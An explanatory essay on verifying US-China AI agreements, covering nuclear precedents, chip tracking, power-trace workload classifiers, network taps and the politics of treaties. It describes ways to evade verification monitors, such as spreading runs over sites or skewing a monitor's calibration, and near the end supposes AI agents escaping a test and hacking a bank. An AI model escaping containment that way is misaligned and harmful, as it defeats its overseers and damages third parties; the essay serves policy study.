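# From AI verification research to diplomatic agreements and lasting institutions

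## What verification is and how it becomes part of an agreement

Verification is the process by which the parties to an agreement gather evidence and judge whether the others are complying. Governments have practised it longest with nuclear weapons. Researchers have recently begun to design an equivalent for artificial intelligence, so that rival states, above all the United States and China, could check what their rivals are training, where, and on how many chips. A government that restrains its AI laboratories, or even just tells a rival what they are doing, wants to know that the rival is doing the same, because the rival may see an advantage in cheating.

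Verification consists of monitoring and compliance judgement. Monitoring is the collection of evidence, such as satellite photographs of a building site, meter readings of the power going into a data centre or an inspector's count of crates. In a compliance judgement, somebody compares the evidence with the text of the agreement and decides whether a mismatch amounts to a violation, which accurate instruments alone don't settle. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), co-written by a former Soviet and Russian arms negotiator, calls the working standard "sufficient confidence". It treats this as a political standard, because certainty is unattainable and what counts as enough depends on the parties' relationship, their past behaviour and the consequences of a violation.

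By the test-ban talks of 1963, Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from seismic data. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes each figure as a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The two sides eventually agreed on a treaty that left out underground tests.

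### Safeguards and arms control

Nuclear verification comes in two main forms. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) criticizes writers on AI who borrow from the nuclear field for not keeping the two distinct.

Safeguards are the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out on civilian nuclear programmes. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Each state declares its material and facilities, and the agency's inspectors then take measurements and samples, fix seals and install cameras. They aim to detect promptly any diversion of material that could be enough for a weapon. For two decades, inspectors mainly checked what states had declared. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 showed that this approach could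 miss undeclared activity, and in 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement giving inspectors more information and wider access. Inspectors therefore have to check whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct.

A state that refuses safeguards, or breaks them, is in noncompliance. The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can then report it to the UN Security Council, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes in proposing a similar escalation process for AI. The agency can do little more, because it works by the consent of its members and, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, cannot enforce anything on its own.

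In arms control verification, states check each other's compliance. The early agreements, including the 1963 test ban and the two American-Soviet agreements of 1972 on missiles and missile defences, relied entirely on national technical means. These are a state's own remote tools, such as satellites and radiation sensors, which need no access from the other side. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of ground-launched missiles, introduced on-site inspection to American-Soviet arms control, meaning visits by foreign or international inspectors under rules agreed in advance. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russians checked American output in Utah.

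When the IAEA protects a host's information, it is mostly guarding commercial know-how, such as the design of a plant. Arms control inspectors come near military secrets, and Mayhew and colleagues find that states are warier of letting them in. This difference matters for AI because anyone proposing an "IAEA for AI" can easily assume that states will allow the same access to data centres, which they regard as strategic assets, as they do to civilian reactors.

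### The running example

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, offers a case to test these ideas on, in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance every AI training run that uses more than a set amount of compute on covered chips. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes a model. Compute is the processing, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Neither country may carry out a run above the threshold without declaring it and submitting it to monitoring.

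This bargain gives each country warning about the other's AI training but lets both train whatever they like. Daley states the assumptions it depends on: both governments want fewer strategic surprises, neither expects a small lead to turn into a lasting monopoly, and a scramble to catch up would hurt them more than secrecy would help. If a lead in AI turns out to be decisive, the leader has little reason to sign. Daley also leaves out the other countries that host chips and cloud services, whose cooperation a real arrangement would need.

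AI verification shares features with both nuclear arms control and nuclear safeguards. As in arms control, the agreement is between rivals with secrets to protect. But the activity is largely commercial, and the hardest question is whether anything has gone undeclared, which safeguards inspectors also faced after Iraq.

### Six steps from a sensor to a lasting arrangement

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an international AI agreement into rules, an institution to enforce them, and technical mechanisms for verifying compliance, and assesses only whether the mechanisms are technically feasible. Most of what can go wrong in Daley's case involves the rules and the institution. To turn a laboratory method into a working agreement, the parties have to detect the activity, define it in treaty text, agree on access, judge the evidence, respond to a breach and maintain the arrangement over time.

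Detection is mostly an engineering problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes locating the chips first, either with inspectors who count them and install cameras or with hardware that reports its own position. The next step is to rule out sites too small to matter. The remaining sites would do "compute accounting", in which each operator keeps a register of what its chips have done and a verifier checks it, perhaps by re-running part of the work. The operator would have to show that the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a forbidden run.

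Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, which comes to 7.2 million chip-hours, and the verifier can account for 7 million of them. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, the remaining 200,000 chip-hours could hide at most 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is far below a threshold of 10^25, so the site passes. But fourteen such sites working together would have just enough unexplained time for a run over the threshold, and developers are getting better at spreading one run over many places. The run could go ahead even if every meter were accurate and every site passed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to splitting bank transfers to stay under a reporting limit.

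Negotiators and lawyers, working with engineers, have to decide in the treaty text whether those fourteen sites count as one run. They also have to specify whether the threshold is a total (FLOP) or a speed (FLOP per second), and which chip types it covers. Cold War negotiators made similar choices. Their treaties counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and dealt with the warheads only indirectly, through agreed counting rules. Compute is also an indirect measure of what a model can do, and it can become less accurate. A more efficient training method, or more computation when a finished model answers, may produce the capability the parties wanted notice of, even if the training run stays below the threshold and the sensors measure it correctly.

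Vague wording is a different risk. Negotiators who cannot agree sometimes choose language that each side can read its own way. Mayhew and colleagues acknowledge that this helps when the disputed point is a side issue, though it can cause trouble later. Mistranslations also happen. In 2009, Hillary Clinton gave Sergey Lavrov a button that was supposed to say "reset" in Russian but said "overload".

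Negotiators may draft the rules on access, but the host's military and intelligence agencies have to operate under them. The usual compromise is managed access, which lets the host shield its secrets as long as it still answers the inspector's question. In Daley's case, an inspector might need to know whether a cluster ran an undeclared job in March. The host could cover the racks and hand over chip-hour totals, or both sides could rely on an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and displays only an agreed answer such as yes or no. It is uncertain whether that would satisfy both governments, and Daley argues that a remedy for one verification problem can make another worse.

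An access clause has no effect until the agreement enters into force. That normally requires ratification, in which each state formally accepts the treaty, usually after approval under its domestic law, which gives legislatures a say. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, so nobody can carry out the on-site inspections meant to clear up ambiguous signals. Its network of seismic, underwater-sound, low-frequency-sound and radionuclide stations is nevertheless largely running and sends data to an international centre. START II, a 1993 agreement between the United States and Russia to cut warheads further, also had detailed inspection protocols, but trouble over ratification delayed it and it was abandoned in 2002. Under Daley's arrangement, legislators would have to pass national laws requiring laboratories, cloud providers and data-centre operators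 to keep tamper-evident records, as well as ratifying the agreement.

Suppose the agreement is in force and the records from one cluster show nine days in which 4,000 chips drew full power with no declared job. In Daley's design, the first to notice would be a technical secretariat, the permanent staff that runs monitoring and inspections, which the two countries would govern jointly. The staff would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for managed access, but they could not decide for Washington or Beijing that the other had cheated. In practice, each government decides for itself which violations would be "significant" and what chance of catching them is "acceptable", and the two governments negotiate from those positions.

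To handle arguments of this kind, American-Soviet and American-Russian treaties set up consultative commissions, standing bodies in which the parties settle questions of compliance and technical detail. These commissions don't always succeed. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations and its commission could not resolve the dispute. Mayhew and colleagues put much of the blame on the parties' failure to use the commission fully. They advise governments to raise suspicions early and in private, because a public accusation tends to become fixed policy.

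Once a government concludes that there has been a breach, political leaders decide how to respond, and speed starts to matter more than accuracy. Daley wants the parties to agree on the consequences beforehand, beginning with tougher inspections or the suspension of reciprocal market access. He also wants checks during training, because a report that arrives after the other side has trained and copied the model comes too late to serve as a warning.

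The time available may also shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI and finds that as the stock of compute grows during the pause, a secret project needs less time to reach the frozen frontier. In one worked example, cooperation can hold only through month 18.9. That figure doesn't apply to Daley's case, which involves no freeze, but more compute shortens the time available there too. If a run needs 60 days to reach the threshold and a secretariat needs 40 days to get inspectors on site, they arrive with 20 days to spare. If the cluster is twice as fast, the run needs only 30 days and the inspectors arrive ten days late, even though the sensors, treaty and staff are the same.

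To sustain the arrangement, governments have to fund it, staff it and keep its definitions current, and legislatures control much of the money. In 2009 the United States and Russia chose not to extend START I, their most detailed inspection treaty, mainly because of its cost, and negotiated New START with lighter procedures. New START has now expired with no successor, and Mayhew and colleagues worry that governments will lose the ability to negotiate another treaty as the people who know how to do it leave. Good engineering does little to protect a system from losing political support. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed a system with an information barrier for checking weapons material, concentrating on plutonium. The project lost political momentum before they had settled how to authenticate the equipment, and no treaty has yet used such a system.

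This last step would be harder for an AI agreement, because chips and training methods change faster than missiles did. The parties would probably need a commission with authority to revise the chip list and the threshold, since each revision that required ratification would give a legislature another chance to refuse. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) have sketched an AI Treaty Organization that would monitor continuously and send inspectors when something looked odd. They say its staffing, trigger calibration and access provisions still need to be worked out.

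### The position in late 2026

The arrangements between Washington and Beijing contain no verification. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes statements in which the two governments agreed in September 2026 on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. According to the US Treasury Secretary, their leaders also agreed in November that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

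People who want more than this disagree about what stands in the way. One view is that better verification tools would make agreement possible. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, attributes past nuclear agreements "largely" to technology. Another view is that the limit is political. Panda and McKeon say this was true of nuclear weapons, both within states and between them, and expect the same for AI. A third view is that states should negotiate a binding treaty with inspectors now, without waiting for the tools to mature. Scher and Thiergart's work lends support to this view, as they argue that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, if governments have the political will to grant it.

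## The view that better verification tools would make agreement possible

Two governments can both prefer a shared limit on AI training to an open race and still refuse to sign an agreement. If neither can see what the other is doing, a government that keeps to the limit may fall behind one that cheats. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players end up worse off because neither can rely on the other to cooperate. The report argues that reliable verification can "transform strategic deadlocks into viable compromises". It cites the INF Treaty as a precedent, which the United States and the Soviet Union reached after new ways of checking missiles gave them more options to negotiate over.

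In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) already see signs of this deadlock. Lawmakers in the United States and China both seem to have backed away from stricter AI rules so as not to fall behind each other. Verification could also have a commercial benefit. The United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, and it might let American companies sell more of them if it could check how buyers used them. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit which warns that powerful AI built under current conditions would probably kill everyone. They write that effective verification "could be a catalyst for international agreements".

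On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes their request that the government support joint work with other countries on "the technical and governance tools needed" to control the speed of automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the statement, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. "Governance tools" covers more than verification, but the signatories evidently want the tools to exist before they are needed.

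Harack and colleagues do not claim that good verification tools would produce a treaty by themselves, and they accept that most AI computation will stay unverifiable without political will. They claim that governments have fewer deals to choose from while the tools are missing, and that engineers can start work on them now. The strength of this argument depends on how much of the technology is still missing.

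### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. A verifier has to confirm that a developer produced its declared models in the way it claims, that those models meet the agreed rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody is running a hidden data centre. The paper covers only large-scale activity, meaning thousands of AI chips over several months. Drawing on the literature and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could, in its full form, perform all four tasks alone.

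| Layer | What the verifier observes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records the chip makes of its own activity | Chips whose security both sides trust; insecure ones may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Devices that both sides have vetted, installed next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements, set against re-runs of declared work | Sensors on site and a separate trusted cluster |
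| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know about violations | A safe way for staff to reach the verifier |
| Interviews | Staff's answers, and inconsistencies between them | The right to question staff |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants' reports, hacked systems | None from the host |

If one side distrusts the chips' own records, it can still rely on the taps or the interviews. But some layers are much closer to ready than others. Governments could start fairly soon on the three that involve people, though nobody knows how well they would work. The three that involve hardware could give much finer detail, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

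### Counting and locating chips

Verification has to begin with finding the chips, because sensors can't help at a site that nobody has declared. In the low-tech option in Scher and Thiergart's report, inspectors count chips and install cameras. This requires physical access but almost no new technology, and states could begin almost immediately, according to MIRI's *Summary* of their work.

The high-tech alternative is for a chip to report its own position. Several servers around the world send it a message and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key to prove its identity. The key is the weak point, because a state that extracted it could put it in another machine that replies from the approved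 location. MIRI says current chip security isn't designed to stop an attacker with a state's resources.

Scher and Thiergart would track new chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, because so few companies can make the chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines. For chips already sold, the best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. However, it has identified the facilities that house only 15% of the total. Scher and Thiergart's rough guess is that around a million chips might remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

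Satellites can find some data centres. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. One researcher's image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. According to the paper, deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out.

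A patient cheat could break an agreement like Daley's while staying below 10,000 chips, the size that satellites reliably detect. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, 10,000 chips would pass a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days, and 1,000 chips would do so in less than four months. The estimate of what satellites can detect rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

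Dispersed training makes the search harder. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread a large training run over many sites with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that verification must cover small data centres as well as large ones. *How to Catch a GPU* cites estimates that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

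### Telling training from ordinary use

Once inspectors have found a cluster, they need to know what it is being used for. The same chips can train a new model or run a finished one for customers (inference). In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought it would be difficult to use power consumption to tell training from inference if a state was trying to disguise them, and researchers have since tried to tell them apart this way.

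Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program, and trained a classifier to sort them. It separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training can be recognised by a brief dip in power during the optimiser update, when the chip changes the model's parameters, which inference doesn't produce.

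They then tried to fool the classifier with four disguises. For three of them, it still caught at least 99% of training, although it had no examples of the disguise in question. The fourth used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, and scattered the updates among decoy inference. The classifier caught this between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time once the researchers added a rule to detect the power dip. The disguises also reduced the cheat's training speed by between 28% and 69% compared with ordinary full training.

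An earlier study by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, which Gargiulo and Kulp summarize, used readings from the chip's own monitoring software. It did about as well overall but caught only 43% of training in its hardest case. The method's more serious weakness is that the operator controls the software and could replay readings from innocent work. An outside probe avoids this, but it requires letting the verifier put equipment inside the data centre and probably keep somebody there.

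Both studies needed examples of forbidden work, but Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no such examples. The verifier records the supply current of the operator's own chip during declared work, then raises an alarm whenever the current stops matching that record. On one H200, this monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

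These results are better than the 2024 doubts would suggest, but they come from one chip running a small model of 168 million parameters, with an operator who did not adapt to the detector. False alarms could also be a problem at scale. If each chip separately produced them at the same rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have more than 1,100 an hour. One event is far too few to establish a rate, and a verifier could wait for alarms from many chips at once, but nobody has shown that this works on a full cluster.

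Kimpson also found that an operator can defeat the monitor by tampering with the recording of declared work used to set its alarm threshold. The threshold is the score that only 5% of the recording's five-second windows exceed. If the operator secretly trains a model for about 5% of the recording, the threshold rises and later training can go undetected. Adding 90 seconds of training (18 windows) to roughly half an hour of declared work (340 windows) was enough to hide one kind of concealed run completely. The tampering was not apparent, because the monitor raised no alarms on declared work and still detected undisguised training when tested with a known job. To prevent this, the verifier would have to control what the chip was running on the day of the recording, and negotiators would have to agree on that access.

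### Capturing what leaves the data centre

A network tap provides different evidence. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a tap to sit on every data link between a cluster and the outside world. For each batch of traffic, it would compute a hash, a short string that changes if anybody alters the data but doesn't reveal the contents. The verifier would receive only the hashes. Months later, it could pick some at random and require the operator to produce the original data in a secure facility, where software would check whether the declared work generated it. If an operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record.

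Most of the design deals with the two sides' distrust of each other. An operator might hide messages in the unused parts of a data packet or in the gaps between packets. To prevent this, the device would release packets on a fixed schedule and overwrite the unused parts with random numbers that both sides helped to generate. The operator might also fear that the device was being used to spy on it. An optical splitter would give the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so neither government would have to trust the other's processor.

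The tap aims to stop anyone getting a trained model out of the building, though it doesn't stop a secret training run inside. It has a large weakness, because language models' answers vary slightly from one run to the next and an operator could hide data in the variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes the answers exactly repeatable would reduce the leak, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published some.

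Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months, with parts costing less than the engineers' time. They point out that similar hardware already cleans up network traffic at high speed. Their estimate leaves out the work of ensuring that a data centre has no other way to communicate, such as by radio or through the power line.

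Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder measure that wouldn't require anyone to read the traffic. Large training runs need chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas answering a customer takes very little. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but restrict the connections between groups, leaving enough capacity for text but too little for training. They expect this to need only minor changes to existing equipment, along with physical access to make sure the limits stay in place. They also discuss a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip, compare its memory with the declared work and destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In 2024 they estimated that one version would take less than two years to design and test.

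### Re-running work in a data centre both sides trust

Hashes and power readings only help if someone can compare them with the work the operator declared. Rerunning part of that work would show whether the results match, but a developer won't hand its code and models to a rival. Harack and colleagues therefore propose that data centres install narrow-purpose verification hardware to record hashes of the data, code and models they use. The parties would also jointly build and inspect a neutral data centre, and guard it so that neither could take anything out.

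In Daley's case, suppose China declares a training run and the United States wants to check it. The Chinese operator would bring the original code and data to the neutral site, where comparing them with the earlier hashes would prove they were genuine. Test software would then examine them, perhaps repeating part of the run, and give both governments the agreed result without revealing the code or data. The Americans could also keep some of their tests secret, since an operator who knew them all could prepare a run that passed while breaking the rules.

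Part of this already works on a small scale. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The participants inspected the code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing that data to each other. Such exchanges can use confidential computing, a security feature in recent Nvidia chips that keeps data hidden while the chip processes it. Harack considers confidential computing good enough for commercial models but wouldn't rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break in.

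The neutral data centre does not exist, and Harack and colleagues say that research is still needed to produce a realistic plan for one. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Baker and colleagues say that researchers also still need tests for code and data that a cheat has designed to pass a partial re-run.

New security features inside AI chips could in principle give the clearest view, because the chip handles every piece of data itself. They would also take the longest to arrive, since a handful of companies would have to agree to add them and the new chips would need several years to become a meaningful share of the world's stock. Even then, a government couldn't be sure what it had bought, because no one can check the whole structure of a cutting-edge chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues are therefore more hopeful about separate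 devices, which can use older and simpler manufacturing methods and might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy.

Their overall estimate is longer. They regard rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but expect them to be verifiable after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI in weapons to improve only from "very limited" to "limited" over the same period. The equipment moves around, it does some of a state's most sensitive work, and militaries are unlikely to accept detailed checks on it. An agreement that relied on these tools could cover the training of a military model in a large data centre much more easily than the model's use in a drone.

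The researchers made these forecasts themselves, mostly about devices that no determined attacker has yet tried to defeat. A demonstration may take only a few months, but mass production, installation in thousands of buildings and testing by two hostile intelligence services would come afterwards. Nobody has given a detailed budget for those steps.

### Asking the people involved

Whistleblowers and interviews need no new hardware. A large secret project requires engineers, managers and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme as a model. It gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants in an authoritarian state would risk more than their jobs, so he also proposes asylum for whistleblowers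 and their families. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent for interviews, since it entitles inspectors to question staff at the facilities they visit.

If no one comes forward, it is hard to tell whether there is no violation or whether the people involved are few and loyal. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three personnel layers as unclear for reasons like these. Polygraphs won't resolve the uncertainty, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

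### Checking limits on research

All the methods so far concern the use of chips. MIRI wants an agreement that would also ban some research, because better algorithms would gradually weaken a limit on compute. Scher's paper on how to verify such a ban, presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), lists 28 possible mechanisms, from search warrants and sting operations to software that monitors employees' computers.

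Small experiments make verification difficult. Scher cites an earlier MIRI study, which found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with computing capacity equal to fewer than eight H100 chips. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable.

He therefore puts more weight on detecting the larger experiments that would follow. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a secret laboratory would eventually want to test its discoveries on a big cluster, and the verifier would already be watching most big clusters. Inspectors could require operators to submit the code for each training run, and software could search it for methods that nobody had published before the ban. At declared AI companies, similar software could scan research code and experiment logs and report only possible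 violations. The verifier would still need to make sure that it received the right code and that nobody had tricked the reviewing software.

Scher also expects the ban itself to reduce research. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to push the frontier forward, and most would probably stop if the research became a crime. He guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he admits this is speculative. The most difficult problem is a secret data centre, where researchers could both test ideas and use the results without going near a monitored cluster. The problem would get worse if AI systems learned to do the research themselves, because a secret project would then need chips but hardly any staff who might inform on it. He remains unsure how easy the restrictions would be to verify.

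### The nuclear record

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, looks to history for evidence that such problems are manageable. He compares three kinds of nuclear agreement: those against the spread of weapons, those limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and those restricting tests. The strongest verification system of each kind had no known major failure and caught the few serious attempts at cheating on record. Weaker systems did fail, including the early safeguards in Iraq.

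He then considers the main objections governments might raise to verifying AI training and, for each, looks for a nuclear case that was at least as hard. States may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Inspections would be expensive, but by his rough calculation they would cost no more than the ones states already accept for civilian nuclear material. A lack of precedent might hold governments back, but the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. Washington and Moscow, for example, tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before extending them to long-range ones.

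The comparison holds only if governments and researchers develop secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing private data, and set up a limited verification system early, with legal powers that governments can expand quickly. Baker also restricts his argument to training on very large numbers of specialized chips, verified by mechanisms built into the chips, which Harack and colleagues now consider the slowest route. He notes that states may accept less cost and intrusion for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, because AI security is a lower priority for them.

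The record is limited because he found only a handful of serious attempts to cheat, and any that succeeded completely would be missing from it. It is also better evidence that violations get caught than that agreements last. The nuclear systems detected, among other violations, the development of a banned type of missile, and the INF Treaty collapsed over an accusation of that kind.

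## The view that politics, not technology, sets the limit

The INF Treaty's very intrusive inspections could not save it once the United States and Russia stopped settling their disputes. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and James McKeon argue that relations between rival states and each state's domestic politics have been the main obstacles throughout the history of nuclear verification, although governments sometimes also lacked the right instruments. They expect ambitious proposals for AI to meet the same political obstacles. They value the engineers' work but worry about turning it into a diplomatic agreement and a lasting institution, which they call "an inherently human problem".

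Fear is part of the difficulty, because the more damage a technology could do in an enemy's hands, the harder it is for governments to avoid planning for the worst case. American strategists never entirely stopped worrying about a Soviet first strike, and Panda and McKeon see similar fears that a superintelligence will escape control or that a rival will cross a key AI threshold first. They advise against designing verification around such cases. In Daley's arrangement, for example, a verifier might account for 97% of a site's chip-hours. An official who assumes that the rest went into a secret weapon will want 99%, then 99.9%, and may still oppose the agreement.

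The Center for Humane Technology's podcast discussion *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them* presents the opposite view. Its host argues that nuclear rivals could not rely on each other's promises until engineers had built ways to count warheads and to tell a weapons programme from a power station. One guest, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives two examples. A network of about 300 monitoring stations made it possible to agree on a ban on underground tests, and he says that no country that signed the ban has tested since. He also says the INF Treaty was possible because an X-ray machine at a Soviet missile factory could measure each missile's diameter without exposing the rest of its design.

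Much of this history fits Panda and McKeon's view better. Cold War negotiators never solved the problem of counting warheads but signed treaties anyway. The test-ban treaty's monitoring stations have not been enough to bring it into force, though they probably discourage testing, since a government that tested in secret would expect others to notice.

Fist's X-ray example is stronger, because the machine let the Soviet Union reveal one measurement and keep the rest of the design secret, which must have made the concession easier. But X-ray imaging was about ninety years old by 1987. The change was in the Soviet leadership, which was now willing to let Americans set up such equipment outside a missile factory.

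In the same discussion, the host says that three months earlier, anyone predicting that the United States and China would talk about coordinating on AI would have sounded crazy. He and Fist credit the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose skill at cyberattacks worried both governments. A shared fear had changed the politics while the verification tools were still unfinished. The other guest, Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, wants those tools ready before governments agree on what to restrict. Panda and McKeon also want technical work to begin early, and they propose an exchange between experts. The two camps therefore differ mainly in how much they expect such work to achieve.

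### What arms control negotiators expect

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded Gladstone AI, interviewed arms control negotiators about the prospects for an AI treaty. They titled their analysis "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty". Jeremie Harris told the podcast host Liron Shapira that a treaty was a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to approve it.

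People who have taken a treaty through negotiation and ratification know where such efforts fail, so their testimony deserves some weight. How much weight depends on who they are, but Shapira identifies them only as "the top arms control negotiators". A veteran of the missile talks with Moscow would have little experience of such negotiations with Beijing, because the United States and China have never concluded a treaty limiting their nuclear forces. Negotiators who recently watched New START expire without a successor may also be pessimistic about treaties in general. In addition, the interviewers who chose whom to ask had spent years warning officials about AI.

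The forecast is also narrower than the title suggests, because it assumes that present conditions continue, and the brothers don't expect them to. They are preparing for what they call an "AI Chernobyl", an accident serious enough to frighten both presidents into negotiating. In Jeremie Harris's example, 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die, after which Trump meets Xi directly. A deal might then be politically possible, but he says that today's verification technology couldn't confirm with confidence that China had stopped. The brothers therefore agree with Panda and McKeon about present conditions, but their view of what would happen after such an accident is closer to that of the Center for Humane Technology.

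Some American opponents reject the goal of limiting AI by agreement. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) begin *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* with AI's potential to greatly increase a state's power, which is why governments are investing so much in it. A senator who thinks American security depends on having the strongest AI could refuse a limit even if the reports from every Chinese chip were accurate. Supporters of cooperation are also cautious. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) published a proposal for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country works on safety separately, because binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now.

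### Starting with steps that need no verification

If politics is the obstacle, governments can begin with steps that require less political agreement. The steps usually proposed are confidence-building measures, which are mostly non-binding and aim to reduce misunderstanding between rivals. War on the Rocks (2026), an American publication on defence and foreign policy, argues for using them between the United States and China.

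Its argument begins with the difficulty of AI arms control. The same technology has civilian and military uses, so cheating is hard to detect and states are reluctant to disclose what they can do. Nobody knows how large the military advantages will be, which makes governments unwilling to accept limits. Yet neither the United States nor China wants a war that starts by mistake. In spring 2026, during the American military operation against Iran, a false intelligence report generated by AI reportedly came close to starting one between them.

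The Cold War crisis channels between Washington and Moscow are a useful model for AI because they began with nuclear crises and came to cover computer networks without a new arms control treaty. The two governments set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the Americans used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two governments agreed to add Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose work they extended to cyber incidents in 2013. Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

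Such measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing the military information it had promised under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. War on the Rocks adds that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself, and that they are unlikely to deter a government that has decided to attack.

The simplest proposal is for governments to notify each other of incidents. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese bank. Chinese officials see an attack coming from American servers and cannot tell whether the US government ordered it. If the US government named the company and the servers involved within an hour, the officials could compare that information with their own records. However, a government could also use such a message to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident.

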